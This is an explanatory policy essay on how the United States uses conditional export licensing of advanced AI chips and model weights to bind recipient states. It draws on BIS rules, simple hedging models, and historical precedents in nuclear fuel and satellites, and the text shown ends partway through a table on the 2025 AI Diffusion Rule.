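# Conditional access to AI chips and models as a way of binding states to the United States

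## The chips, models and export rules involved

American companies design most of the world's advanced AI chips and build the strongest AI models. Almost every other country that wants either must buy from them, and since 2022 the US government has used its power over those sales as a tool of foreign policy. Conditional access means that supply depends on what the buying state does, promises or lets inspectors see. An American official might ask a government to keep Chinese companies out of a new data centre, or to account for where each chip is, and approve the shipment once it agrees.

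The "leader" is the state whose firms supply the best chips and models, for now the United States. A "recipient" is a state that wants chips or models it cannot make itself at the same quality. The United States is betting that recipients that depend on its technology will side with it, but they may instead resent the conditions on access and look for another supplier. Which happens depends a good deal on what the chips do, how officials measure them, and how far American law reaches.

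### Why anyone needs thousands of chips

An AI model consists mostly of a long list of numbers, called weights. To produce an answer, a computer multiplies the user's input by these numbers and adds up the results, layer after layer. An advanced AI chip, such as Nvidia's H100, can do many more of these calculations at once than an ordinary processor because it has thousands of small arithmetic units working in parallel, with nearby memory fast enough to keep them supplied with data.

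Training, the process of finding good weights, takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. Engineers commonly estimate six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with 400 billion weights, about the size of the largest one Meta released in 2024, would therefore need 3.6 × 10^25 operations to train on 15 trillion tokens. One H100 can perform at most about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and in practice might sustain 40% of that. At that rate, a single chip would need nearly 2,900 years, and 16,000 chips would need a little over two months if the links between them were fast enough.

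Running the finished model takes less work per answer but still needs several chips. Stored at eight bits each, the model's 400 billion weights fill 400 gigabytes, and an H100 holds 80, so one copy needs at least five chips. A service with millions of users runs many copies at once. For export policy, the number of chips therefore matters as much as their quality, since a few smuggled chips make little difference to a national AI programme but a few thousand can make a large one.

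### Who supplies what

Nvidia sells most of the world's AI chips. AMD, also American, is its main rival in the open market, and Google and Amazon design chips for their own data centres. Nvidia and AMD own no factories for these processors and rely on TSMC in Taiwan, which needs lithography machines that only ASML of the Netherlands makes. Most of the fast memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea. The American lead therefore depends on factories in allied and partner territory, which explains some of the unusual features of American export law.

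Many customers rent computing over the internet from a cloud provider instead of buying chips. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold more than half of that market. Renting complicates export control because a Chinese company can use a chip in Malaysia without importing anything. Officials use the term "diversion" for cases where chips, or their computing power, end up with a user who was not allowed to have them.

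Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest models. They generally keep the weights on computers they control and sell access, so they can cut a customer off. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and the developer cannot take it back. The best open-weight models come from China. It is the only country besides the United States with serious competitors at every stage from chips to models, though its factories make far fewer advanced chips.

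### Measuring a chip

American rules need a number that separates a controlled chip from an ordinary one. The main number is total processing performance, or TPP. The agency in charge is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gives the formula:

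TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of "multiply-accumulate" steps, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The 2 in the formula reflects that manufacturers count each step as two operations, so in practice one can multiply the speed on a data sheet by the bit length. A chip reaches the threshold of 4,800 with 300 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, or 600 trillion at 8 bits. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

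The values below come from Nvidia's published speeds. The last column uses a limit of 12,000,000 TPP. In November 2026, BIS began to require a licence for chips bound for any data centre that provides more than this to companies from China and other embargoed countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

| Chip | Peak speed (trillion operations per second) | Bit length | TPP | Chips needed to pass 12,000,000 TPP |
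|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 16 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| H100 (server version) | 989 | 16 | 15,824 | 759 |
| B200 | 4,500 | 8 | 36,000 | 334 |

The A100, which Nvidia launched in 2020, is only just over the threshold. The H100 reaches more than three times the threshold, and the B200, from the later Blackwell generation, more than seven times. Nvidia often advertises speeds that assume "sparsity", a shortcut that skips some of the multiplications and doubles the stated speed. BIS counts only the dense speed, without the shortcut, so a calculation from the advertised speed gives about 31,700 for an H100, twice the correct figure.

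A chipmaker could try to slip under 4,800 by selling many smaller chips. BIS therefore also looks at performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. A data-centre chip with a TPP of only 1,600 falls under the strictest category if its density is 5.92 or more. (The H100 scores about 19.)

TPP is still a crude measure because it leaves out memory, whose speed often determines how fast a model runs. Nvidia's H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but faster memory, so it is better for serving large models. BIS seems to have recognized this, because when it relaxed its policy on some sales to China in January 2026, it limited both TPP and memory bandwidth. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) gives the limits as a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 and AMD's comparable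 MI325X meet both limits, but the B200 does not.

### How a licence works

An export licence is government permission to ship a controlled item to a given place or user. The seller looks up the item's classification number (3A090 for AI chips) and checks whether an item with that number needs a licence for the destination, the buyer and the intended use. If it does, the seller applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS says its officials examine the item and its end use, weigh the reliability of each party to the deal and consult any available intelligence. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State may also review the application.

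A buyer's chance of getting a licence depends on the review policy that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announces alongside the licence requirement. An application should succeed under a presumption of approval unless officials find a problem, and should fail under a presumption of denial. Case-by-case review lies between the two and leaves officials the most room to bargain. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* moved the H200 and similar chips bound for China or Macau from presumed denial to case-by-case review, though they still needed a licence.

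A licence exception is standing permission to ship without an individual licence if the seller meets certain conditions. One example, Notified Advanced Computing, dates from 2023. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describes it as covering chips just below the restricted threshold, with notice to the government. It also covers a few powerful gaming chips. An exception can save a recipient state months because the buyer doesn't have to wait for a decision in Washington.

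The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sorts countries into groups. The most important for chips is Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. The State Department decides which countries are on the list. BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* lists China, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Venezuela, among others, in D:5. Macau is not in the group, but the chip rules treat it much the same way.

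In its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed that a seller needs a licence to ship advanced chips to any firm that is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, or whose ultimate parent is, wherever the firm operates. The requirement therefore applies to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore.

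### Chips made outside the United States

Under the foreign direct product rule, US law applies to an H100 shipped from a factory in Taiwan to a data centre in the Gulf, even if the chip never enters the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* sets out two ways a foreign-made AI chip can come under US jurisdiction. In the first, the chip is the direct product of certain controlled US technology or software, such as circuit design software. In the second, the factory that made the chip, or a major piece of equipment in that factory, is the direct product of such technology or software. Equipment here includes testing machines.

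The second route covers almost all advanced chips made outside China, because practically every factory that makes them uses some American tools. A chip that a Korean start-up designs and TSMC manufactures can need permission from Washington before it goes to a third country. The rule once applied only to certain destinations and to buyers with headquarters in D:5 or Macau. It now covers advanced computing chips worldwide, and Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept this scope when it rewrote other parts of the regulations in November 2026. A chip covered by the rule does not always need a licence, but the seller still has to check the destination, user and use, as it would for a chip made in the United States.

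This limits what a recipient state can gain by seeking better terms from America's allies. A buyer that wants to escape US conditions altogether needs a supplier that doesn't rely on these tools and software, or one willing to defy the rule, which in practice probably means China.

### The China controls of 2022 and 2023

On October 7, 2022, BIS restricted the sale to China of advanced AI chips, the computers that contain them and the equipment for making advanced chips, citing China's military modernisation and surveillance. The rule at first covered a chip only if it combined high computing power with fast links to other chips, so Nvidia sold Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which had slower links. In October 2023 BIS dropped the test for links and adopted the TPP and density thresholds described above. It also extended the controls beyond China, setting a presumption of denial for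 all of Country Group D:5 and Macau. Exports to a further set of countries, including non-adversaries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, now required a US licence, with a presumption of approval unless the buyer or its parent was headquartered in D:5 or Macau.

### Two aims, and where they collide

The US government wants to deny China the best computing power and have everyone else build on American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stated both aims in a November 2026 press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). It wrote that the United States was committed to "promoting the global adoption of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes" while keeping sensitive technology from uses that threaten national security.

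"Super Intelligence" in that title means ordinary AI. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, in the language of federal agencies (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Existing legal definitions did not change, according to Dickey in *AI by any other name?*. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that some agencies have continued to write "AI". In recent US documents, "SI chips" therefore means AI chips and does not imply machines that outthink people.

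The same November rule shows how the aims can conflict. BIS worried that chips sold to Southeast Asia and elsewhere would end up serving Chinese companies, so it required licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, none of which is under an arms embargo. Morrison Foerster add that BIS exempted shipments to qualifying users with American headquarters, subject to reporting. A Malaysian data-centre company must now have a licence for chips that a qualifying American competitor in Malaysia can receive without one. That may well reduce diversion, but it also gives Malaysia a reason to question whether it should depend on the United States for chips.

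In May 2025, BIS abandoned a Biden-era scheme that sorted the world into three country tiers. Among its reasons, it cited the damage to relations with dozens of second-tier countries, according to the research company Kharon. But eighteen months later, it judged that the danger of diversion justified more limited restrictions of the same kind.

### What a recipient state can do

A recipient state facing conditions has roughly three options. It can align with the leader, relying on it and accepting its terms. Scholars of international relations also call this bandwagoning. (AI researchers use "alignment" for something unrelated, getting a model to act as its developers intend.) It can hedge, using the leader's technology while paying to keep a second supplier or a domestic alternative. Or it can switch, making a rival its main source.

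A state is hedging if it buys Nvidia chips for most of its needs and also spends money on a Chinese cluster or a weaker chip of its own that it would not otherwise want. Governments often announce that they are keeping their options open, but a minister's speech about technological sovereignty doesn't count as hedging unless the state also spends money. The labels "alignment", "hedging" and "switching" can still be hard to apply. A government that runs a Chinese open-weight model on American chips appears to be aligning in hardware and switching in software. Assessing chips, cloud services and models separately is usually more informative than giving the whole country one label.

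How much the leader can demand depends largely on the state's outside option, what it could still get if it refused the terms. If the alternative is a much weaker chip in tiny quantities, the leader can ask for a lot. As the alternative improves, the same conditions become harder to impose, and a state that has been hedging can switch more easily because it has already put effort into keeping the alternative available.

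## How conditional supply can tie a state to its supplier, and when it has failed

The economist Albert Hirschman explained in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) how governments can use trade to gain influence. In one of his examples, Nazi Germany supplied more than half of Bulgaria's imports in 1938 and bought more than half of its exports, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2% of Germany's trade. Either government could have stopped this trade with little effect on Germany, but Bulgaria would have had to find new buyers for most of its exports. Bulgarian ministers therefore had good reason to consider German wishes even without a threat from Berlin.

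The stronger side's influence depends on how much the weaker side gains from the trade and how easily the weaker side could find another partner. Hirschman also pointed out that firms that depend on the trade will lobby for good relations with the country they trade with. A company that has spent billions on a data centre full of Nvidia chips will probably urge its own government to accept American terms.

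Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025) describes how the economists Ernest Liu and David Yang tested Hirschman's predictions with modern data. They found that China has outsized power over its trading partners, and that the United States has less than the size of its economy would suggest. But this result is about trade as a whole. A country that can buy soybeans from Brazil instead of the United States may still have no other supplier for 50,000 advanced chips.

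### Chokepoints and lock-in

Hirschman studied pairs of countries, whereas the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, studied networks that many countries rely on at once. One of their examples is SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels through which banks send each other payment instructions. About 500 firms in 22 countries used it in 1977, and by 2016 some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries did. Each bank that joined made SWIFT more useful to the others and harder for them to leave.

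A government with authority over such a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, and shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. To do either, it needs legal or physical control of the hub and domestic institutions able to use that control. If several countries share the hubs, they have to cooperate.

By this standard, the United States is well placed in AI chips but not fully in control. It has a capable licensing agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), and the foreign direct product rule extends its legal claims to factories in Taiwan. But it still depends on Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and others to cooperate. Chips also differ from payment messages because the buyer takes possession of them, so stopping new sales doesn't disable the chips already sold.

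Customers can try to get around a chokepoint. Before the First World War, Britain dominated the world's undersea telegraph cables. Germany responded by developing wireless, according to the historian Heidi Tworek, whom Farrell and Newman cite.

Such escapes are rare partly because of lock-in, meaning that a technology becomes more expensive to leave the longer one uses it. Engineers who work with Nvidia chips usually rely on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Switching to Huawei's chips means adapting and retesting software built on CUDA, retraining staff and often redesigning the data centre's internal network. A government could face these costs even if Huawei's chips were as good as Nvidia's.

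Lock-in helps the leader only once a state has started building on its technology. Before that, a careful government will anticipate the lock-in and ask for guarantees. Lock-in can also help the rival, since a country that spends five years building on Huawei would be just as hard to win back. This is one argument for supplying states early and on easy terms.

### Why an offer needs two credible promises

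A supplier and a recipient may disagree on whether conditional access is a reward or a punishment. In *The Power of Positive Sanctions* (1971), David Baldwin proposed judging this by what the recipient expected when the other side began trying to influence it. A promised improvement on those expectations is a positive sanction, and a threatened loss is a negative one. For example, a $100 bonus is not a reward to someone who expected $200.

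Until November 2026, a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent could generally buy advanced chips without a US licence. An official in Washington may regard a licence as a favour, but the company is only regaining access it used to have. Baldwin wrote that "Today's reward may lay the groundwork for tomorrow's threat". A state that receives chips for several years will plan around them, and will then experience a refusal as a loss.

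Baldwin also noticed that a promise is usually expensive when it works, because the other side has complied and expects its reward, while a threat is usually expensive when it fails, because the state that made it then has to carry it out. Conditional access combines the two, because the leader has to supply states that comply and turn away paying customers that don't. Supplying access is usually profitable, unlike giving foreign aid, but in a shortage each chip that goes abroad is one that a customer at home wanted.

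Baldwin expected threats to cause resentment that would spill over into other issues and last for years, and rewards to do the opposite. These hypotheses came largely from psychology and sociology, and Baldwin did not test them on governments.

For a conditional offer to work, the recipient must believe that the leader will supply it if it keeps the terms and will withhold supply if it breaks them. Suppose that the supply is worth V to the recipient and the terms cost it c. Its chance of receiving the supply is s if it complies and b if it breaks the terms. Leaving other suppliers aside, complying pays when

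(s − b) × V > c

If supply is worth 100 to the recipient (V) and the burden of complying is 20 (c), complying has to raise the chance of supply by more than 20 percentage points. A leader that supplies 95% of compliant states and 10% of cheats clears that threshold, with a gap of 85 points. If it supplies 70% of compliant states and 50% of cheats, the gap is only 20 points and the recipient gains nothing by complying. The leader can therefore undermine its own offer by supplying cheats too often or compliant states too rarely.

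Both promises are hard to keep. Withholding supply costs the leader's companies money and may hand the customer to a rival, and the offending state may be an ally that hosts an important military base. Supplying compliant states means resisting pressure from domestic buyers during a shortage and keeping the deal after an election. It also means not adding new conditions once the recipient has put up its buildings and power lines and can no longer easily walk away. Giving officials wide discretion makes the threat to withhold supply more believable because they can act quickly against a cheat, but it also weakens the promise to compliant states, who could be cut off just as quickly.

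### A small model of the choice

In *Theorizing Hedging*, Kuik (2026) argues that states other than the great powers usually hedge when the stakes and uncertainty are high. Kuik has described hedgers in Southeast Asia as combining "returns-maximizing" options with opposing "risk-contingency" options. With chips, a state might place a large Nvidia order for the returns and keep a smaller cluster of Chinese processors as the contingency.

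*Light or Heavy Hedging* (2020) uses a stricter definition, under which a hedging state must also avoid taking sides. A government that has promised to keep Chinese firms out of its data centres would arguably fail that test, even if it keeps a fallback supplier. But neutrality is harder to measure than spending on a second supplier.

A simple model shows when that spending is worthwhile. The model is illustrative, and its numbers are invented.

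- V_L is the value of the leader's supply to the recipient, and V_R the value of the rival's.
- p is the chance that the leader's supply continues, and q the chance that the rival's does.
- c is the cost of the leader's conditions.
- d is the cost of keeping a second supplier.

The expected payoffs are:

- Align: pV_L − c
- Switch: qV_R
- Hedge: pV_L + (1 − p)qV_R − c − d

A hedging state uses the leader's supply while it lasts. If that supply fails, which happens with probability 1 − p, the state falls back on the rival, whose supply is available with probability q. It pays for the conditions and the second supplier either way. Subtracting the payoff from aligning leaves (1 − p)qV_R − d, so hedging beats aligning when

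(1 − p)qV_R > d

As with insurance, the backup has to be worth more, on average, than it costs. The table uses V_L = 100, q = 0.9, c = 20 and d = 12.

| Leader's reliability (p) | Value of rival's supply (V_R) | Align | Hedge | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 55 | **75** | 65.5 | 49.5 |
| 0.7 | 55 | 50 | **52.9** | 49.5 |
| 0.95 | 75 | **75** | 66.4 | 67.5 |
| 0.7 | 75 | 50 | 58.3 | **67.5** |

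With a reliable leader and a weak rival, the backup is worth about 2.5 on average and costs 12, so the state aligns. If the leader's reliability falls to 0.7, the backup is worth nearly 15, so the state hedges. The state switches from aligning to hedging at a reliability of about 0.76.

The cost of the conditions, c, doesn't affect the choice between aligning and hedging, because the state bears it either way. If the leader halved c from 20 to 10, aligning would yield 60 and hedging 62.9, so the state would still hedge. Easier terms make switching less attractive, but they don't remove the reason to keep a backup. Raising reliability from 0.7 to 0.8 would remove it, because with c still at 20, aligning would yield 60 and hedging 57.9.

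A better rival doesn't necessarily lead to more hedging. With V_R at 75, hedging isn't the best choice at any level of reliability. The state aligns if p is above 0.875 and switches if it is below. Hedging suits a state whose alternative is good enough to use in an emergency but too poor to rely on every day.

The model assumes that the backup can take over completely, although a small cluster would cover only the most urgent work. It treats p and q as independent, but a war in East Asia could interrupt both supplies. It also ignores that the leader might punish hedging by cutting supply, which would lower p. And because it covers only one period, it leaves out how purchases today could help the rival build better chips for everyone later.

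It also leaves out domestic politics. Kuik thinks that structural conditions largely explain why states start or stop hedging, while domestic factors explain why they hedge in different ways. Korolev (2025), in *When Hedging Fails*, argues that hedging has worked for some smaller powers and harmed others.

### What an exclusivity clause does

A leader may be tempted to forbid a state from using the second supplier. In the model, an exclusivity clause removes the option to hedge, so the state must choose between aligning and switching.

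With the weaker rival and a reliability of 0.7, the clause barely works. The state would have preferred to hedge, which yields 52.9, but it now aligns for 50 because switching yields 49.5. If it estimated the leader's reliability at 0.65, hedging would yield 50.3, switching 49.5 and aligning only 45. The clause would then cause the state to switch to the rival, whereas without it the state would have remained the leader's customer and kept a Chinese backup.

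The clause wins over hedgers that put the leader's reliability between about 0.70 and 0.76 but loses those that put it between about 0.63 and 0.70. An official in Washington is unlikely to know whether a foreign government's private estimate is above or below 0.70. When reliability is very high, the state will readily accept the clause, but it would not have paid for a backup anyway.

A hedging state still accepts the leader's conditions, including any inspections, so the leader may do better to tolerate a modest second supplier than to force a choice. Other concerns, such as fear of espionage through Chinese equipment or a wish to deprive Huawei of customers, may still justify demanding exclusivity and risking the loss of some buyers.

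### Reactor fuel in the 1970s

The United States once held a similar position in nuclear fuel. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% of the isotope uranium-235, but the most common type of reactor needs fuel with about 3%. Few countries could raise the share, a process called enrichment, on a commercial scale. The United States had spare capacity in the large enrichment plants it had built for its weapons programme, so it supplied foreign reactors under agreements that limited the fuel to peaceful use. In *Nuclear Fuel Assurance*, a study for the US Department of Energy, Neff and Jacoby (1979) estimated that American contracts still served roughly 90% of demand outside the centrally planned economies.

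In 1973, the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the enrichment plants, replaced its flexible contracts with rigid ones. Customers had to commit eight years before a reactor needed its first fuel and faced heavy penalties if they cancelled. Even so, by the summer of 1974 the commission had contracts for 323,000 megawatts of reactors, according to an official's account in the records of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). (A large reactor produces about 1,000 megawatts.) That was all its three plants could serve, even after planned improvements, so it stopped taking new orders.

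Neff and Jacoby report that in July 1974 requests for another 91,000 megawatts were pending, 75,000 of them from foreign customers. The commission offered some of these customers contracts that depended on the United States going ahead with plutonium recycling. A month later, President Nixon promised to honour those contracts whether or not it did.

The customers left waiting had not broken any terms, yet others seemed to be getting special treatment. GAO's *Allocation of Uranium Enrichment Services to Fuel Foreign and Domestic Nuclear Reactors* recounts that in June 1974 the commission signed provisional contracts for one reactor in Egypt, one in Israel and two in Iran, to honour recent presidential commitments. A European utility could reasonably have concluded that following the rules was not enough to secure its fuel.

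It would be easy to say that the closing of the order book drove Europe to other suppliers, but the dates don't fit. European utilities and reactor companies began signing Soviet enrichment contracts in 1970. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands founded the enrichment company Urenco in the same year, and the French-led consortium Eurodif followed in 1972. In March 1973, *International contracts on uranium enrichment* (1973), a paper from France's atomic energy commission, argued that a sole American supplier gave the contracts a strongly political character and that users should develop an alternative. (The commission was hardly neutral, since Eurodif used French technology.)

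Neff and Jacoby trace the early moves largely to commercial rivalry. European companies were starting to export reactors and probably saw the American hold on fuel as a handicap. In 1971, the United States proposed sharing responsibility for new enrichment plants, but it also insisted on protecting its own component makers and keeping access to every market, which seems to have made Europeans more suspicious. Dependence alone apparently led them to look for alternatives, before the United States had refused to supply anyone. The events of 1973 and 1974 then gave them reason to move faster.

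Customers were willing to pay for the extra security. Urenco and Eurodif charged significantly more than the United States, though Soviet prices were slightly lower than American ones. Italy's 25% share of Eurodif entitled it to enough enrichment for 23,000 megawatts of reactors, but it expected to have at most 4,000 megawatts in the early to mid-1980s. The excess was partly insurance and partly the result of bad forecasting, because countries all over Europe built fewer reactors than they had planned.

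The oil crisis of 1973–74 also made nuclear power more attractive in Europe and Japan. American domestic policy contributed much to the shortage, because the government wanted private companies to build the next plants. The US State Department's *Report Prepared by an Ad Hoc Interagency Study Group* describes a group led by the construction company Bechtel that hoped to open one in the early to mid-1980s, at a cost of nearly $3 billion. In the model's terms, p fell for reasons largely unrelated to how the customers behaved.

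Most new political conditions came later. In May 1974, India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In March 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission began to examine sensitive exports more closely. This added delays that looked like an export ban to people abroad, and West Germany's research minister cited them as a reason to become more independent.

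The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 generally required recipients to accept inspection of all their nuclear facilities as a condition of supply. They also needed American consent to reprocess US-supplied fuel or pass it on. The Act required the government to renegotiate existing agreements to match, so states that had already built reactors faced new terms. It allowed exceptions, but the president, the NRC and Congress all had a role in deciding them, which made the outcome hard to predict.

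Urenco had been delivering fuel since 1976 and Eurodif was due to start in 1979, so the Act can't explain why they were founded. But the Act may have strengthened the case for using them. Neff and Jacoby warned that insecure supply gave countries a reason to build their own enrichment and plutonium plants, which American policy was trying to prevent.

The market did change. NZPA's *Soviets' $200M nuclear business* reports 1977 testimony by Joseph Nye, a senior State Department official, that Soviet plants had enriched two-thirds of the uranium then fuelling Western European reactors. Neff and Jacoby gave their figure of 90% only two years later, but it covers contracts across the whole non-communist world, including the large American fleet, while Nye's covers the fuel then in use in Western Europe.

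By 1990, most utilities could buy from any of four main producers, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. The magazine put USEC, the newly privatised American enricher, at about 41% of new long-term sales in 1998 and early 1999, with Urenco at 31% and Eurodif at 19%. The fall from 90% to 41% is only a rough guide because it compares existing contracts with new sales.

Suppliers did win some concessions by setting conditions. Canada, a major source of uranium, stopped exports in 1977 to customers that had not accepted its stricter terms. Japan accepted those terms in January 1978. The European Community held out and got Canada to suspend its demand for a veto over reprocessing, in return for progress on inspections. Canada was also under pressure, because the embargo had tied up contracts worth more than $300 million and its mining companies wanted a settlement.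 The customers had time to wait. Neff and Jacoby calculated that most major nuclear nations could keep their reactors running for three to six years after losing their uranium supply.

### Satellites after 1999

In the 1990s, American companies launched some of their commercial satellites on Chinese rockets. Investigators examined whether two of these companies, Loral and Hughes, had helped Chinese engineers learn from launch failures. Congress responded by moving communications satellites from the Commerce Department's export rules to the State Department's munitions list. The change took effect in March 1999 and placed the satellites under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which also cover missiles and tanks.

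The change also affected foreign manufacturers. A European company that put a single ITAR-controlled American part in a satellite needed American permission to send the satellite to a launch site abroad, and it effectively could not get permission for a launch in China.

The French-led manufacturer Alcatel, whose satellite business later became Thales Alenia Space, began to offer satellites it described as free of ITAR parts. China launched one, Chinasat 6B, in 2007, and operators in Hong Kong and Indonesia also bought such satellites and launched them on Chinese rockets. These buyers could use cheaper launches and no longer had to wait for a decision in Washington.

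Critics of the rules often cited figures showing that the American share of commercial satellite manufacturing fell from about 83% before 1999 to about 50% some years later. Export controls probably explain only part of this fall. The collapse of the telecommunications boom after 2000 cut orders sharply, and European governments had spent decades building up their own space industry. Companies worldwide ordered only about twenty large communications satellites in a typical year, so a few contracts could shift market shares substantially. The ITAR-free satellites are better evidence of the controls' effect than market share, because their maker advertised them specifically for their lack of American parts.

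Despite their label, the French satellites also contained some ITAR-controlled American parts, which the component maker Aeroflex had wrongly classified as free of those controls. Thales Alenia Space had given up the product line by 2013. By then, Congress had allowed the president to relax the rules, and in 2014 the government returned most commercial satellites to the Commerce Department's control but kept the restrictions on China.

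A chip designer would find it much harder to escape American control this way. Satellite makers only had to replace American parts, but under the foreign direct product rule, a chip supplier would also have to replace American factory equipment. That would take far longer than redesigning a satellite, though the United States would also find the result much harder to reverse.

### When binding should work

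The model gives a limit on how much a leader can ask. A state without a backup prefers the leader to the rival as long as c is below pV_L − qV_R. With the same values as before, the conditions can cost the recipient at most:

| Leader's reliability (p) | Rival's supply worth 55 | Rival's supply worth 75 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 45.5 | 27.5 |
| 0.7 | 20.5 | 2.5 |

The more reliable the leading supplier is and the weaker its rival, the more it can ask of customer states, from almost nothing up to burdensome inspections and limits on whom they do business with. If its rival is catching up, the supplier can keep its customers by easing its terms or by becoming more reliable, but only becoming more reliable also reduces their incentive to hedge.

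The leader should find it easier to bind states if other suppliers impose similar conditions. From 1975, the main nuclear exporters, including the Soviet Union, met in London to agree on common export terms, which made it harder for buyers to use one exporter's offer to get better terms from another. If the rival in the model also imposed conditions that lowered the state's payoff by 20, the payoff from switching in the table's last row would fall from 67.5 to 47.5, below the 50 from aligning. No such agreement exists for AI chips. China has little reason to join one, because American hardware is better and easier terms are one of the few advantages China can offer.

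The leader must also be able to tell when a state breaks the terms, and be willing to lose the sale. Canada's embargo shows how quickly exporters press for a compromise. If a government announces strict conditions and then waives them for its largest customers, the others learn that they don't have to comply.

The hardest requirement may be to keep supplying compliant states when chips are scarce. The United States could reserve part of its companies' production for these states, or sign contracts that a later administration could not easily cancel, and apply new conditions only to future orders. Each of these steps would leave Washington less able to help its own companies in a shortage or to act against a state it had come to distrust. In 1974, the United States had made no such commitments to its foreign nuclear fuel customers, and the European ones could already turn to two new enrichment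 companies.

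## The three country tiers of the January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule

A week before President Biden left office in January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule set out how many advanced chips almost every country could buy and what each would have to do to get more. It required a licence for advanced chips going anywhere in the world, then relaxed that requirement to different degrees for different countries and companies. It also restricted exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models.

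The rule gave chip buyers figures in advance, in some cases quarter by quarter until 2027, whereas American officials had left nuclear fuel customers uncertain in 1974. Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply, but on May 13 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The rule still shows in detail how a government might ration chips among states, and its critics raised problems that any such scheme would face.

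### Who was in each tier

The word "tier" comes from commentators. The rule itself lists favoured destinations, refers to Country Group D:5 and Macau, and includes provisions for everywhere else.

| Tier | Members | Terms for advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States | No cap, and no licence if the buyer certifies that it will follow certain conditions |
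| Middle | All other countries, including Brazil, India, Indonesia, Israel, Malaysia, Poland, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates | Licence required above a small annual amount, with a cap for each country |
| Bottom | Country Group D:5 and Macau, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea | Licence required, with a presumption of denial |

The top tier has 19 destinations. The White House fact sheet *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) refers to 18 allies and partners because it leaves out the United States. Counts of the middle tier vary more. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* gives a figure of approximately 120 countries, but subtracting the other two tiers from the 193 United Nations members leaves about 150.

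BIS gave two criteria for the top tier. The government needed measures against diversion, and local firms had to be likely to use advanced AI in ways that served interests shared with the United States. The rule contains no assessment of individual countries, so a government left out of the top tier couldn't tell which criterion it had failed. The research firm Rhodium Group pointed out in *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) that such a government also had no way to move up.

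The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) describes the top tier as allies that had sided with Washington on China, particularly on export controls. That fits Japan and the Netherlands, which had restricted exports of chipmaking equipment in 2023. The top tier also includes Taiwan and South Korea, whose factories the American chip industry relies on. But neither explanation explains Poland's placement well, since it is a NATO member that hosts American troops and was put in the middle tier.

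Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the top tier. The other 17 included Poland, Austria, Czechia, Greece and Portugal. Goods normally move freely within the EU, but a German company that bought chips under the top-tier exemption had to promise not to pass them to a company in Poland without permission from BIS. Rhodium Group saw this as splitting the EU's internal market.

Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had needed licences for advanced chips since 2023, so the rule's published allowance could be an improvement for them. Buyers in Poland, Switzerland and Singapore had generally needed no licence and now faced both a licence requirement and a cap. Baldwin's test compares an offer with what the recipient expected beforehand, and by that test the same terms were arguably a reward for Saudi Arabia but a punishment for Poland.

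BIS kept its existing rules for the bottom tier. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* lists the tier's members, which include Haiti, Lebanon and the Central African Republic as well as China. Most were in the tier for reasons unrelated to AI.

BIS also considered where a buyer and its ultimate parent were headquartered. An Emirati company's data centre in France therefore didn't qualify for the top-tier exemption. Companies from top-tier countries could keep some of their privileges when operating abroad.

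### How a middle-tier country could get chips

The rule offered several routes, summarised below. The conversions assume that one H100 has a TPP of 15,824.

| Route | Who the limit applied to | Limit in TPP | Equivalent in H100s | Counted towards the country cap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders | Each buyer | 26.9 million a year | 1,700 | No |
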